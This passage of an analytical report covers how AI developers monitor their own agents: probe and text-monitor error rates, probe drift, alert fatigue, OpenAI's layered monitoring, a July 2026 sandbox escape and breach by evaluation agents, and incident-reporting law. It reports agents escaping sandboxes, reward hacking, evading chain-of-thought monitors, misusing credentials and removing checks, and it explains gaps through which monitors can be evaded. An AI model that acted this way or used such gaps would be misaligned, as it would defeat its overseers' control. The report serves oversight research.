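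At the 10% budget, by contrast, the monitors raised too many false alarms. The main probe flagged 18.7% of harmless cases, and the joint monitor and the text-only monitor each flagged 20.0%, so the problem was not specific to activations. Gao calculates that if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, chance would produce an overshoot as large as the probe's only about 0.17% of the time. The test cases must therefore have differed from those used to set the threshold. False alarms can also cluster in one kind of work. At the 5% threshold, the text monitor flagged 14.3% of harmless cases in a simulated Slack workspace, compared with 2.7% overall.

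None of the four settings supported alarm-policy validity, partly because Gao's standards were strict. Gao required 80% recall at both budgets but does not present that figure as a universal rule. A monitor that catches 64% of high-stakes requests with false alarms on 0.7% of the others could still be a useful first stage. The samples were also small, and the hidden-instruction test had only 38 bad cases, two fewer than the planned minimum. Gao does not claim that activation monitors generally fail. Hollinsworth and colleagues, whose probes did much better on agents, also warn that false positives may be a challenge in realistic deployments.

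Developers should compare monitors at the threshold they intend to use, because the monitor with the higher AUROC can perform worse there. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a monitor for low false alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget its recall rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and it raised fewer false alarms. A similar attempt for the 5% budget cut recall from 71.9% to 57.4%.

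### Alarm if either fires, or only if both do

An operator with a probe and a text monitor can raise an alarm when either one fires or only when both do. Suppose the probe catches 80% of bad tasks and the text monitor catches 70%. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of bad tasks, so the either-or rule catches 94%. The rule that requires both catches 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%. The table also shows results for errors that are not independent, with a 1% false positive rate for each monitor.

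| | Alarm if either fires | Alarm only if both fire |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, independent misses | 94% | 56% |
| Recall, misses overlap as much as possible | 80% | 70% |
| Recall, no shared misses | 100% | 50% |
| False positive rate, independent false alarms | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| False positive rate, identical false alarms | 1% | 1% |

If the monitors' errors were independent, the either-or rule would produce 94 true and about 19,900 false alerts in the million tasks. Requiring both monitors to alert would produce 56 true and about 100 false alerts. But if both monitors react to the same harmless tasks, requiring both loses true alerts without removing any false ones. In general, the either-or rule helps when monitors miss different bad cases, and requiring both helps when they raise different false alarms, according to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), which combined a monitor based on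 sparse autoencoder features with a hand-written rule.

Measurements from robotics show a similar trade-off. *ReAP* (2026) combines a detector that recognises a failure in progress with a predictor that estimates the risk of the robot's next actions. On 150 runs of the robot-control model OpenVLA, 75 of which failed, an either-or rule, which raises an alarm when either monitor fires, caught 62 failures and raised 21 false alarms. Requiring both monitors to fire caught 41 failures and raised six false alarms. On another model, π₀, the either-or rule was clearly better. It caught 51 of 60 failures with three false alarms, while requiring both caught 38 with one false alarm. These counts come from one training run, so the exact numbers could change in another. Requiring both also delays the alarm until the slower monitor fires.

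The same arithmetic applies to two text monitors, but Anthropic's comparison of its classifiers suggested that similar monitors are more likely to share errors. If an alarm requires two monitors of any type to trigger together, a model can avoid the alarm by evading either one.

### Probes after a model update

Updating a model changes the activations that a prompt produces, which can make a probe fail in two ways. The earlier toy probe, with weights (1, −1, 0), scored the harmful example 2 and the harmless one −2. If an update adds 4 to the first number in every activation, the scores become 6 and 2. The harmful example still scores higher, but both now exceed an alarm threshold of 1, so the developer has to move the threshold. If the update instead makes the examples differ only in the third number, which the probe ignores, they get the same score. No threshold can then separate them, and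 the developer has to retrain the probe.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured how often model updates damage the ranking. Duan trained probes on two small open models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes requests, personal information and requests that the model should refuse, then updated the models and tested the unchanged probes. Quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of tests. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method. Across all updates, probes for personal information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of tests, compared with 8% for the refusal probes.

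*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found the same contrast between fine-tuning and quantization. In one test, fine-tuning a model on 256 refusal examples lowered standard probes' performance by 8.1 points. Probes that compare each activation with those of fixed reference examples lost 0.1 to 1.2 points on average across that model's updates.

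After an update, the model's activations usually still contain the information the probe needs. In Duan's tests, a newly trained probe recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. The developer can also repair the old probe without labels by running the same prompts through the old and new models and fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This repaired all 111 damaged probes in a targeted test, although Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered half the loss or brought AUROC above 0.70.

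A probe can become unusable even when its ranking stays intact. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds at a 1% false positive rate and left them unchanged through 16 updates of public models. In the worst case, an update that turned the base model Mistral-7B into an instruction-following model, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In the example of a million tasks, false alarms would rise from about 10,000 to about 151,000. AUROC fell by only 0.0058, so a developer who checked only the ranking would have missed the problem.

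Another update had the opposite effect. Between two instruction-following versions of Mistral-7B, the probe's recall fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, and its false positive rate fell to about a twentieth of the original. This is the more dangerous failure because an operator would see fewer alerts and might take that as an improvement.

In one part of the study, where most updates turned base models into instruction-following ones, the false positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons. In the other part, where most updates were to models that already followed instructions, it at least doubled in two of nine comparisons, fell by more than half in one and changed less in the other six. The updates in the second part are closer to those a deployed model usually receives. However, the two parts also differed in how the models received the prompts, so Shire and Kim do not attribute the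 difference in results to the type of update.

A developer can restore the false positive rate by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and resetting the threshold so that only the top 1% of their scores exceed it. This requires no new labels, and in the first nine comparisons it brought the rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. It does not guarantee good recall, which ranged from 35% to 72% afterward. Developers who use Duan's label-free repair still need this step, because Shire and Kim found that one version of the repair left the false positive rate off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 of their tests.

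The stored prompts also need protection from tampering. With 1,000 prompts, a 1% threshold is near the tenth-highest score, so an attacker who adds ten high-scoring harmful prompts can raise the threshold above the scores of nearly everything the probe should catch. In the tests, recall fell to between 0.6% and 1.7%.

A text monitor does not depend on the updated model's activations, and Duan describes text-based safeguards as easier to reuse across models. Its threshold can still become unsuitable if the new model writes differently, as GPT-6 Astra did with its shorter reasoning. Developers may also update the text monitor itself. Shire and Kim cite work by Berlin, who recalibrates a security detector at every release because retraining changes the detector's scores. Developers should retest a text monitor's threshold whenever the monitor or the model it monitors changes.

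### Alert fatigue

At five minutes each, the 10,089 alerts in the base-rate example would take about 840 hours to review. Reviewers who face that many alerts start to skip or dismiss them without proper checks, a problem known as alert fatigue. This lowers the recall of the whole system, although the monitor's own recall stays the same.

Medicine has the longest record of false alarms. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* cites studies in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug-safety alerts, and others in which 86% to 99% of alerts from clinical monitoring systems were false. A high override rate does not prove alert fatigue, because clinicians are right to dismiss 96% of alerts if those alerts are false. Slower responses to genuine events are better evidence of harm, and *Veritas-RPM* (2026), citing earlier research, notes that clinicians respond to them more slowly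 when many alerts require no action.

Reviewers may also abandon the alerts. In *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025), people who received thousands of alerts a day went back to inspecting the data by hand and missed important events, especially in smaller regions. They also couldn't tell whether a run of uninteresting alerts meant a calm day or a badly set threshold. Operators of an AI monitor would have the same difficulty after an update that made a probe less sensitive. Planting known bad cases in the traffic would help them tell whether the probe was missing incidents.

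*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that each request to approve an agent's action uses up some of the reviewer's attention and makes the reviewer more likely to approve automatically. It finds that safety peaks when the system refers only some of the agent's actions to a person, and declines if it refers more.

Text monitors also cause alert fatigue, but their alerts may be quicker to check because the reviewer can read the suspicious passage. A probe score gives the reviewer less information unless the software also shows which tokens raised it.

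Operators therefore need to set thresholds according to how many alerts their reviewers can handle. Suppose a team can properly review 1,000 of the 10,089 alerts from the million tasks. If it picks them at random, it will find about nine of the 100 bad tasks. A stricter threshold with 60% recall and a 0.05% false positive rate would produce about 560 alerts. The team could read them all and find up to 60 bad tasks, even though the monitor would flag fewer bad tasks than at the looser threshold.

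## How developers combine the two kinds of signal

When reviewers can read only a small part of the traffic, developers can use a cascade of monitors to choose that part. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes one for the company's own agents. It has four layers, numbered 0 to 3, and only layer 0 reads activations.

### OpenAI's four layers

Layer 0 is the activation probes, which OpenAI set for high recall. The activity they flag and a random 5% sample of the activity they do not flag go to Layer 1. Diario TI explains that OpenAI includes the sample because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment.

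The sample is better suited to estimating what share of problems the probes catch than to catching any particular case. Suppose the later layers confirm 300 problems in the flagged activity and five in the sample. If the sample covers 5% of the unflagged activity, that activity contains about 100 problems in total, so the probes caught roughly 300 of 400, or 75%. The estimate is rough with so few cases, and it leaves out anything that Layer 1 also missed. The sample is most likely to catch long violations. A single bad action that the probes overlook has a 5% chance of review, but if an agent misbehaves over 45 stretches of work and OpenAI samples each one independently, the chance that a reviewer sees at least one is about 90%.

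Layer 1 is a language model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use to look for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. It has the same context the agent had when acting, unlike the text monitors in the FIBS comparison. Without that context, a reviewer often can't tell whether an action was permitted.

If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent takes over in Layer 2. According to NDTV Profit, it can look up the purpose of an evaluation, read the available transcripts of the agent under review, reconstruct the order of events and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. The purpose matters because a cybersecurity evaluation may have asked the agent to attack another machine. OpenAI runs two kinds of investigator. The security investigator looks for events that need intervention, such as a sandbox escape,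 and the alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger.

Layer 3 applies to sensitive workloads, including internal Codex use, evaluations and reinforcement learning runs. It compares the transcript with outside evidence, such as network logs, automatic measurements from the machines and records of earlier incidents. This offers some protection against false or incomplete transcripts. The security investigator then decides whether to alert a person. For workloads without this layer, the Layer 2 investigator can alert people directly.

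A probe score affects which activity the reviewer reads, but it does not page anyone by itself. Language models examine the outputs at least twice before OpenAI calls a person, and for sensitive work they also check the logs.

### Workloads that skip the probes

Frontier reinforcement learning runs, which train OpenAI's most advanced models, and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to Layer 1. This costs more, but the reviewer covers all of this traffic instead of only the flagged part and a 5% sample.

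NDTV Profit attributes the exemption to "the sensitivity of the probes", which could mean that the probes miss too much on these workloads for OpenAI to rely on them as a filter, or that they flag so much that filtering would save little computation. In either case, OpenAI evidently does not think the probes should decide what the reviewer reads in its most advanced training runs. In August the company had described activation classifiers as the start of its escalation procedure, so either its practice has changed or the two posts cover different workloads.

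The table combines the accounts in NDTV Profit and Diario TI. Neither mentions any other workload that skips the probes, so evaluations presumably start with the probes.

| Workload | First monitor | Check against logs | Paging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier reinforcement learning | Model reviewer | Yes | At any hour |
| Internal Codex traffic | Model reviewer | Yes | Switched off |
| Evaluations | Probes | Yes | Working hours |
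| Other monitored internal work | Probes | If sensitive | Working hours |

The only workload that can wake someone at night is one that the probes do not filter.

### Who gets paged, and when

When paging is on, high-priority alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes of the first alert. Diario TI reports that false alarms keep the company from leaving paging on around the clock for every workload, which is why most entries in the table show restrictions. A 40-hour working week covers only 24% of the week, so if agents are equally likely to escape at any time, about three-quarters of escapes outside frontier training would happen when nobody could be paged.

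Automatic action can fill part of this gap. Some critical alerts already pause the affected workload during an investigation. OpenAI is also working on a safeguard that would pause activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. Its August procedure asked staff to decide whether to pause activity, so the agent could keep running if nobody read the alert. However, with the new safeguard, a false alarm at night would stop legitimate work when nobody was there to restart it.

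### The July 2026 breach

The breach of Hugging Face began in ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation that OpenAI ran on models with reduced safeguards. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports, from OpenAI's technical account, that most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI describes this model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, gained full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days later.

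OpenAI was not running its misalignment monitors on these evaluations, so the first failure was a lack of coverage. Even a perfectly accurate probe or text monitor could not have raised an alarm if it was not running.

OpenAI's staff also underestimated a correct alert two weeks before the breach. Axios reports that responders traced the cybersecurity tool's alert of 27 June to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. About a month earlier, an internal team had already seen an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without permission.

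### Replaying the breach

In OpenAI's replay, the expanded system raised its first alert about 30 minutes after the sandbox escape and more than 30 hours before the breach. OpenAI believes this would have given responders enough time to interrupt the agents.

OpenAI ran the replay itself, without independent validation. It expanded the monitors after the breach and uses recorded incidents to test them, so it may have adjusted them to the behaviour in the recording. Even a fair replay measures only detection, and staff can receive an alert and still let the agents continue, as happened in June.

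The usefulness of the 30-hour lead also depends on the day of the week. The breach began on Saturday 11 July, so an alert just over 30 hours earlier would have come on Thursday or Friday. If everything had happened a day later, the alert could have come on Saturday or after working hours on Friday. Under the paging rules OpenAI described in October, an alert from an evaluation might then have waited until Monday, after the breach had begun, unless the system paused the evaluation automatically.

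OpenAI reports one result for the whole system, so the replay does not show whether the probes helped catch the escape. Evaluations appear to pass through the probes, so the probes may have flagged it first. The activity could also have reached the reviewer through the random sample, or the reviewer might have caught it just as quickly without the probes.

### The September detection

Business Today describes a live case from September in which the monitors flagged a model's escape to the internet within 15 minutes. OpenAI then paused frontier reinforcement learning while it strengthened its containment.

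This is better evidence than the replay, because the monitors flagged a new event and people acted on the alert. But it is a single success, and there is no count of escapes the system missed. It is even weaker evidence for probes. The pause suggests the model was in a frontier training run. If the October arrangement already applied, traffic from that run skipped the probes, and OpenAI detected the escape from the transcript and logs alone.

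### How much traffic the monitors cover

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August and published a summary on 22 October. They found that about 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July.

In March, by contrast, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported OpenAI's statement that it used its earlier monitor across standard internal deployments. OpenAI said then that less than 0.1% of traffic fell outside that monitor. The two figures cover different periods and may use different denominators, so they do not prove that the March figure was wrong, but they suggest that a developer can overestimate its coverage by a wide margin. A monitor that receives 90% of the traffic and catches 90% of the bad cases in it catches 81% of all bad cases, provided they are spread evenly across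 the traffic.

The tests covered the system as it stood on 21 July, before the expansion, so they do not measure the current one. METR and Redwood also describe the exercise as a pilot in which OpenAI could withhold information it considered confidential. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses METR and Redwood found and is still working on one. METR first announced that all of them were fixed, then corrected its notice on 29 October.

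OpenAI now bases how much it monitors a model on the model's capability. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, it monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment where the model can use tools. For models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, it monitors most workloads. The model behind most of the July activity was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a predecessor of Astra, so an evaluation of a similar model might fall in the second group, where some workloads are not monitored.

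When outside customers use models above its critical cybersecurity threshold, OpenAI monitors the models' tool use but does not routinely send flagged cases to its own human reviewers. The system can pause some conversations and give the user information to review, and business customers can have alerts sent to their security teams. OpenAI's promises not to retain some customers' data can limit the context available to the monitor. How well a person investigates an alert may therefore depend on the customer.

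### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) compares what the three companies had disclosed about their internal agents by 30 October. All three describe layered systems that depend on reading the models' reasoning, which they consider a fragile source of evidence.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, with data to 15 July, describes an automated system that reviews transcripts of internal use after the work is done. The review comes too late to prevent a harmful action, but investigators can use its findings to limit further damage. The monitors are weaker models than the ones they watch, which probably saves computation but may reduce recall. In OpenAI's tests, monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on GPT-5.6 Terra or Luna, partly because OpenAI had optimised the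 monitoring prompt for Sol. OpenAI gives no detection rates for any of the three.

Anthropic says its monitors cover most high-risk internal use, but publishes no percentages. OpenAI supplements its probes with a 5% sample, 25 times the rate of the 0.2% sample that missed Anthropic's three cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic reviewed the traffic containing those incidents only by sampling.

In March, David Rein of METR spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring and found gaps in coverage, one of which Anthropic closed within 24 hours. In October, METR reviewed the August report and agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the safeguards. That conclusion will weaken as the models improve, even if Anthropic's monitoring does not get worse.

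Diario TI lists OpenAI and Anthropic as the two companies that have let outsiders review their systems, so Google DeepMind had no comparable public check as of October. Google has published error rates for probes on Gemini, but these concern users who ask for help with cyberattacks and show little about how well the company monitors its own agents.

Anthropic and Google both use probes as the first check when they screen users' requests for certain dangerous kinds of help. The disclosed systems for monitoring internal agents rely much more on text. One likely reason is that developers can collect or write thousands of requests for help with an attack as training examples, but they have few genuine recordings of an agent escaping its sandbox. Internal traffic is also smaller in volume and riskier, so the expense of having a language model read all of it is easier to justify.

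### Probes from an outside vendor

A developer can also buy internal monitoring. Goodfire sells tools for examining models. Its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and presents probes as a way to detect it efficiently, in real time and at scale. These are a vendor's claims about technology related to its own products. A buyer would still need recall and false positive rates measured on its own agents' work.

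The title also claims more than the reported finding shows. A signal can accompany reward hacking because the model recognises that it is cheating, or because cheating tends to happen in recognisable situations, such as after repeated test failures. A probe could be useful in both cases, but only the first would justify saying that the model knows it is cheating.

Reward hacking is a sensible target for a probe, however. Goodfire describes the agents in the July breach as looking for a way to cheat on their evaluation. A probe for cyberattacks would have been little use in ExploitGym, where attacking was the assigned task. A probe for reward hacking might have distinguished the agents doing the exercise from those trying to cheat. Nobody has published a test of this on the July recordings.

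### Keeping the monitor out of the reward

If training lowers a model's reward whenever a monitor flags its behaviour, the model can learn to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it. OpenAI saw this in its 2025 experiments and designed its October system with the problem in mind. When a misalignment monitor flags a training sample, OpenAI keeps the sample in the training data and leaves its reward unchanged, so the model gains nothing in training by hiding the behaviour from the monitor. Anthropic similarly does not train its models against the monitor that searches its training data for reward hacking.

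Under this rule, a coding agent that passes its tests by altering them still receives the full reward even if the monitor flags it, so training continues to reinforce the cheating. OpenAI has to correct the cause, for example by fixing the tests so that altering them no longer works. This takes longer than reducing the reward, but it removes the incentive to cheat without adding an incentive to hide the cheating.

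OpenAI's monitoring is also asynchronous, so training does not wait for each investigation to finish. This suits the rule, since the reward does not depend on an investigation's result. However, the model can take further actions before anyone has assessed the first one.

The monitors can still influence training indirectly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December, explains that the company tracks misalignment flags during reinforcement learning and uses them in deciding whether to continue, modify or pause a run. This is a reasonable use of the flags, but if a developer modifies a run several times and keeps the version with the fewest flags, that version may behave better or may only be better at avoiding the monitor. The pressure to avoid the monitor is much weaker than it would be with a penalty on every sample, because people make such decisions a few times in a run,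 whereas rewards shape the model at every step.

A signal not used in these decisions would help distinguish the two cases. Since frontier runs skip the probes, OpenAI could reserve probe scores for comparing versions. If the text flags fell while the probe scores stayed high, concealment would be one explanation worth investigating. OpenAI has not said that it does this.

### A weakening text layer

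Layers 1 to 3 all depend on text, and disclosures since October suggest that one part of it, the model's written reasoning, is becoming less reliable. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and his co-authors (2026) examined two properties that should make a model harder to monitor through this reasoning: the ability to solve problems without writing any reasoning out, and control over what the written reasoning contains. Models that predicted ordinary text better after their initial training were also better at reasoning without writing, and some changes in architecture improved this ability too. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models could increase control. The researchers call both properties imperfect proxies, but expect chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder as models become more capable.

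OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in the commentator thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. Thezvi expects such monitoring to have little value soon in the cases that matter most, but accepts that monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. Commands and network connections remain visible when the reasoning is uninformative, so Layer 3 should lose less value than Layer 1.

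Pachocki and his co-authors mention activations and actions as other evidence that monitors can use. The published results do not yet show that probes could take over the reviewer's work. OpenAI has not given a recall or false positive rate for its Layer 0, and exempts the workloads where a missed escape could matter most. In December, AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) described many monitoring techniques as new and their effectiveness and limits as "poorly understood".

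Developers can produce some of the missing evidence by deliberately provoking models to misbehave. OpenAI describes auditor agents that change a task repeatedly, adapting each attempt to the model's last response. The agents have drawn out cases in which a model used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked its progress or invented replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI also uses these cases to test whether its safeguards would detect and contain such behaviour. The company warns that monitors may miss misbehaviour, and that safeguards that block actions make it harder to learn what a model would have done without them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, therefore lists monitoring as one of several defences, alongside sandboxing and blocking safeguards.

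Outside evaluators could make the results more credible. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, proposes that independent testers work inside a developer and check six claims about its monitoring. The first three are that monitors cover every internal deployment, that they would detect an agent operating outside its developer's control, and that they can themselves be trusted. Apollo has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. With enough access, an evaluator could also rerun the July recording with the probes switched off and then with the reviewer restricted to what the probes had flagged. Comparing the alert times would show whether the probes sped up detection, made no difference or filtered out evidence that the reviewer would have caught.

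## Whether an internal signal alone should open an incident

In OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, a high probe score sends an agent's work to a reviewer, and the response goes no further unless the reviewer finds a problem in the transcript. If a probe could reveal dangers that the reviewer can't see, its score might justify further action without the reviewer's confirmation, but the developer would then be acting on evidence that is often wrong.

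"Opening an incident" has two meanings. Inside a company, it means starting a response, for example by assigning an investigator or pausing the agent. In law, it means an event meets a definition that requires the company to notify an authority. A company can start an internal response on any evidence it likes, so the legal definitions matter mainly for notification.

### One alarm under current definitions

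Suppose a developer uses the coding agent on its own software. After a task, the agent reports that it stayed within its permissions, and a deception probe gives this statement one of the highest scores the developer has recorded. The transcript, tool calls and network logs contain no sign of a problem. The agent runs on one of the largest models, which are subject to the strictest rules.

The table shows how five texts apply to this case: the EU's AI Act, the EU code of practice for general-purpose models, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and definitions from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

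| Text | Deciding words | Is the alarm alone reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "directly or indirectly leads to" harm | No |
| EU code of practice | "reasonable grounds to believe" | No, but repeated alarms could require the company to reassess its safety framework |
| SB 53 | "uses deceptive techniques" | No, unless other evidence establishes the deception and the risk |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | "reasonable belief" | Probably not, but the developer must report on weaker evidence than in California |
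| OECD definitions | "leads to" harm | They create no duty to report, and the case is a hazard at most |

### The EU rules

Under the AI Act, an incident is serious only if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. An internal signal alone has led to none of these. A provider may have to report before it is sure of the cause, because the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* also covers cases where there is a "reasonable likelihood" that the system caused the harm. But that likelihood concerns the link between the system and the harm, so there must still be a harm to report.

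Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires incident reporting for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, so it may not cover a coding agent. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* gave August 2026 as its start date, but the EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists creating an "early warning system" for harmful patterns as one purpose of reporting. But because the definition of an incident requires harm, a report can give early warning only to people who have not yet been affected.

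Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, which took effect in August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies can meet these duties by signing the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which commits them to report serious incidents. The coding agent's alarm is not a serious incident, but signatories must also reassess their safety framework if they have reasonable grounds to believe that it is no longer adequate. The code's examples of such grounds include near misses that point to unacceptable risk, safeguards that have become less effective, and material changes in a model's "propensities".

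A single probe score would probably not meet that standard. A sustained rise in deception scores after a model update might meet it, if the developer had ruled out a shift in the probe. If the developer then changed its framework, it would have to send the new version and the reasons for the change to the EU's AI Office within five business days of confirming the new version. The AI Office could therefore learn of the problem without receiving an incident report.

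### California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, lists four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The fourth is when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

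In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) identify this clause as the only one in the EU and Californian rules that can be triggered without confirmed harm. The alarm alone would still not qualify, because a probe score is only evidence that the agent may have been deceptive. The developer would also have to know what the agent was hiding and why it made a catastrophe more likely. If investigators found that the agent had disabled a security log and lied about it, the clause could apply even if nobody was hurt.

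Sandbagging on a test of dangerous capabilities is a harder case. Such a test is meant to measure what a model can do, so the exemption for evaluations designed to elicit deception might not apply. The only outward sign would be wrong answers, so whether the developer had anything to report could depend on internal evidence.

New York's definition, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), has the same four parts and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The two states differ mainly in when the deadline starts. California allows 15 days after a developer discovers an incident. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives the developer 72 hours after it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to support a reasonable belief that one has. Both states shorten the limit to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

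When bad cases are rare, most alarms are false, so a single alarm cannot support a reasonable belief. If a second probe gave the same result and the agent repeatedly lied about its permissions in reruns, the developer would have a much stronger basis for one but would still have to connect the deception to catastrophic risk.

New York's original bill, the New York State Assembly's *A. 6453*, had a broader definition. It included the theft of model weights, a critical failure of controls, and a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user", if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The bill still would not clearly have covered a probe score, since every category describes something that happens outside the network. The new oversight office can consider additional reporting requirements for developers under *N.Y.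 General Business Law Section 1429* (2026), as reproduced by Public.Law.

### Incident or hazard

The OECD's definition of an incident, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, covers an "event, circumstance or series of events" that leads to harm. The OECD classifies potential harm separately, as a hazard. The coding agent's alarm is at most evidence of a hazard, such as an open route out of the agent's sandbox.

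Other definitions use one name for both categories. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, as incidents. Its working definition would let a developer record the open route as an incident before anyone used it, but an unexplained score would not qualify because it is not an event.

### Harm that cannot be undone

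The most urgent argument for acting on internal signals is that some harms are irreversible by the time anyone can see them. Gomez and colleagues say escalation before harm is justified when all three of these conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the source of the risk and its consequences. For example, a developer might see a model help with a biological weapon but not see what the user does next.

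Three kinds of event trigger immediate escalation under the framework: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and loss of the developer's control. The idea comes from the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report any occurrence of smallpox, however few people are ill.

This is a good argument for acting before harm, but a weaker one for acting on a probe alone. A case of smallpox is an observed illness, whereas a probe score is more like an unconfirmed positive screening test. Gomez and colleagues' three triggers are also events that people can confirm without reading a model's activations.

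Notifying an authority would also come too late to prevent many of these harms. If the coding agent is about to delete a database, a report within 72 hours will not save the data, but software that holds the command for a minute might. The risk of irreversible harm is therefore a stronger reason to hold actions automatically than to report them.

Whether a hold is worthwhile depends on how much disruption it causes and on the chance that the alarm is right. In the earlier example of a million tasks, about one alert in 112 was correct. If a hold always prevented the harm, it would be worthwhile when the harm was at least 112 times as bad as the disruption. Delaying a command that would delete a company's records easily meets that condition. Stopping a training run for a night is far more disruptive, so the developer would need either a much larger potential harm or better evidence to justify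 it.

### Learning from near misses

Serious accidents are rare, so industries that study only accidents have few cases to learn from. Gomez and colleagues point to international aviation rules, which require no-blame investigations of near misses, and to banking rules that treat near-miss data as an input to risk management.

In one of their tests, a platform for AI agents had exposed its database. The actual harm scored 2 to 3 on a five-point scale, but an attacker who exploited the exposure could have raised it to 4 or 5. A rule based only on actual harm would have missed most of the danger. Their near-miss criterion classified the case as an "alert", which calls for sharing information or offering support but not an international emergency response.

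Internal signals could help developers find near misses, but an alarm is not itself a near miss. Radar and both crews can confirm that two aircraft passed too close, whereas a high probe score leaves investigators to find out whether anything nearly happened. If the agent had found an open route out of its sandbox, other developers could learn from the hazard, but if the probe had reacted to the word "permission", the finding would mainly be useful to whoever trained the probe.

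Developers should still log strong alarms, because they may become important later. The European Commission's code warns that information leading up to an incident "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a company learns of it. Storing every activation would take a lot of space, but investigators can recompute the probe's score if the developer keeps the probe, the model weights and the agent's full context.

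Several weak alarms can also be more informative than one strong alarm. Gomez and colleagues assess incidents with the same root cause together, as EU rules require for technology failures at financial firms. They also recommend watching for abnormal changes in the rate of a continuing harm, as banks do when they compare fraud losses with a normal level. They propose this for psychological harm to chatbot users, but it would also work for probe alarms. If alarms doubled after the developer gave the agent a new tool, a review would be justified even if no single score was convincing. The increase might still be harmless, for example if a phrase in the tool's documentation sets off the probe.

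### When the text cannot settle the matter

A rule that requires suspicious output before opening an incident would miss lies that look exactly like honest statements. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe detected such lies when two models gave the same denial but only one was lying. Under this rule, developers might not investigate the lying model until it acted on its hidden goal.

This is a strong reason to let an internal signal open a review, but a weaker reason to treat the signal as proof. The researchers had built both models and already knew which one was lying. A developer who gets the same reading from a new model doesn't already know whether that model is lying.

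If a model denies favouring a particular company, the developer can still look for other evidence by asking it for purchasing advice in hundreds of different settings and counting how often it recommends that company. Any corroboration required before notifying an authority can therefore come from outside the suspicious conversation.

### The objection that nothing has happened

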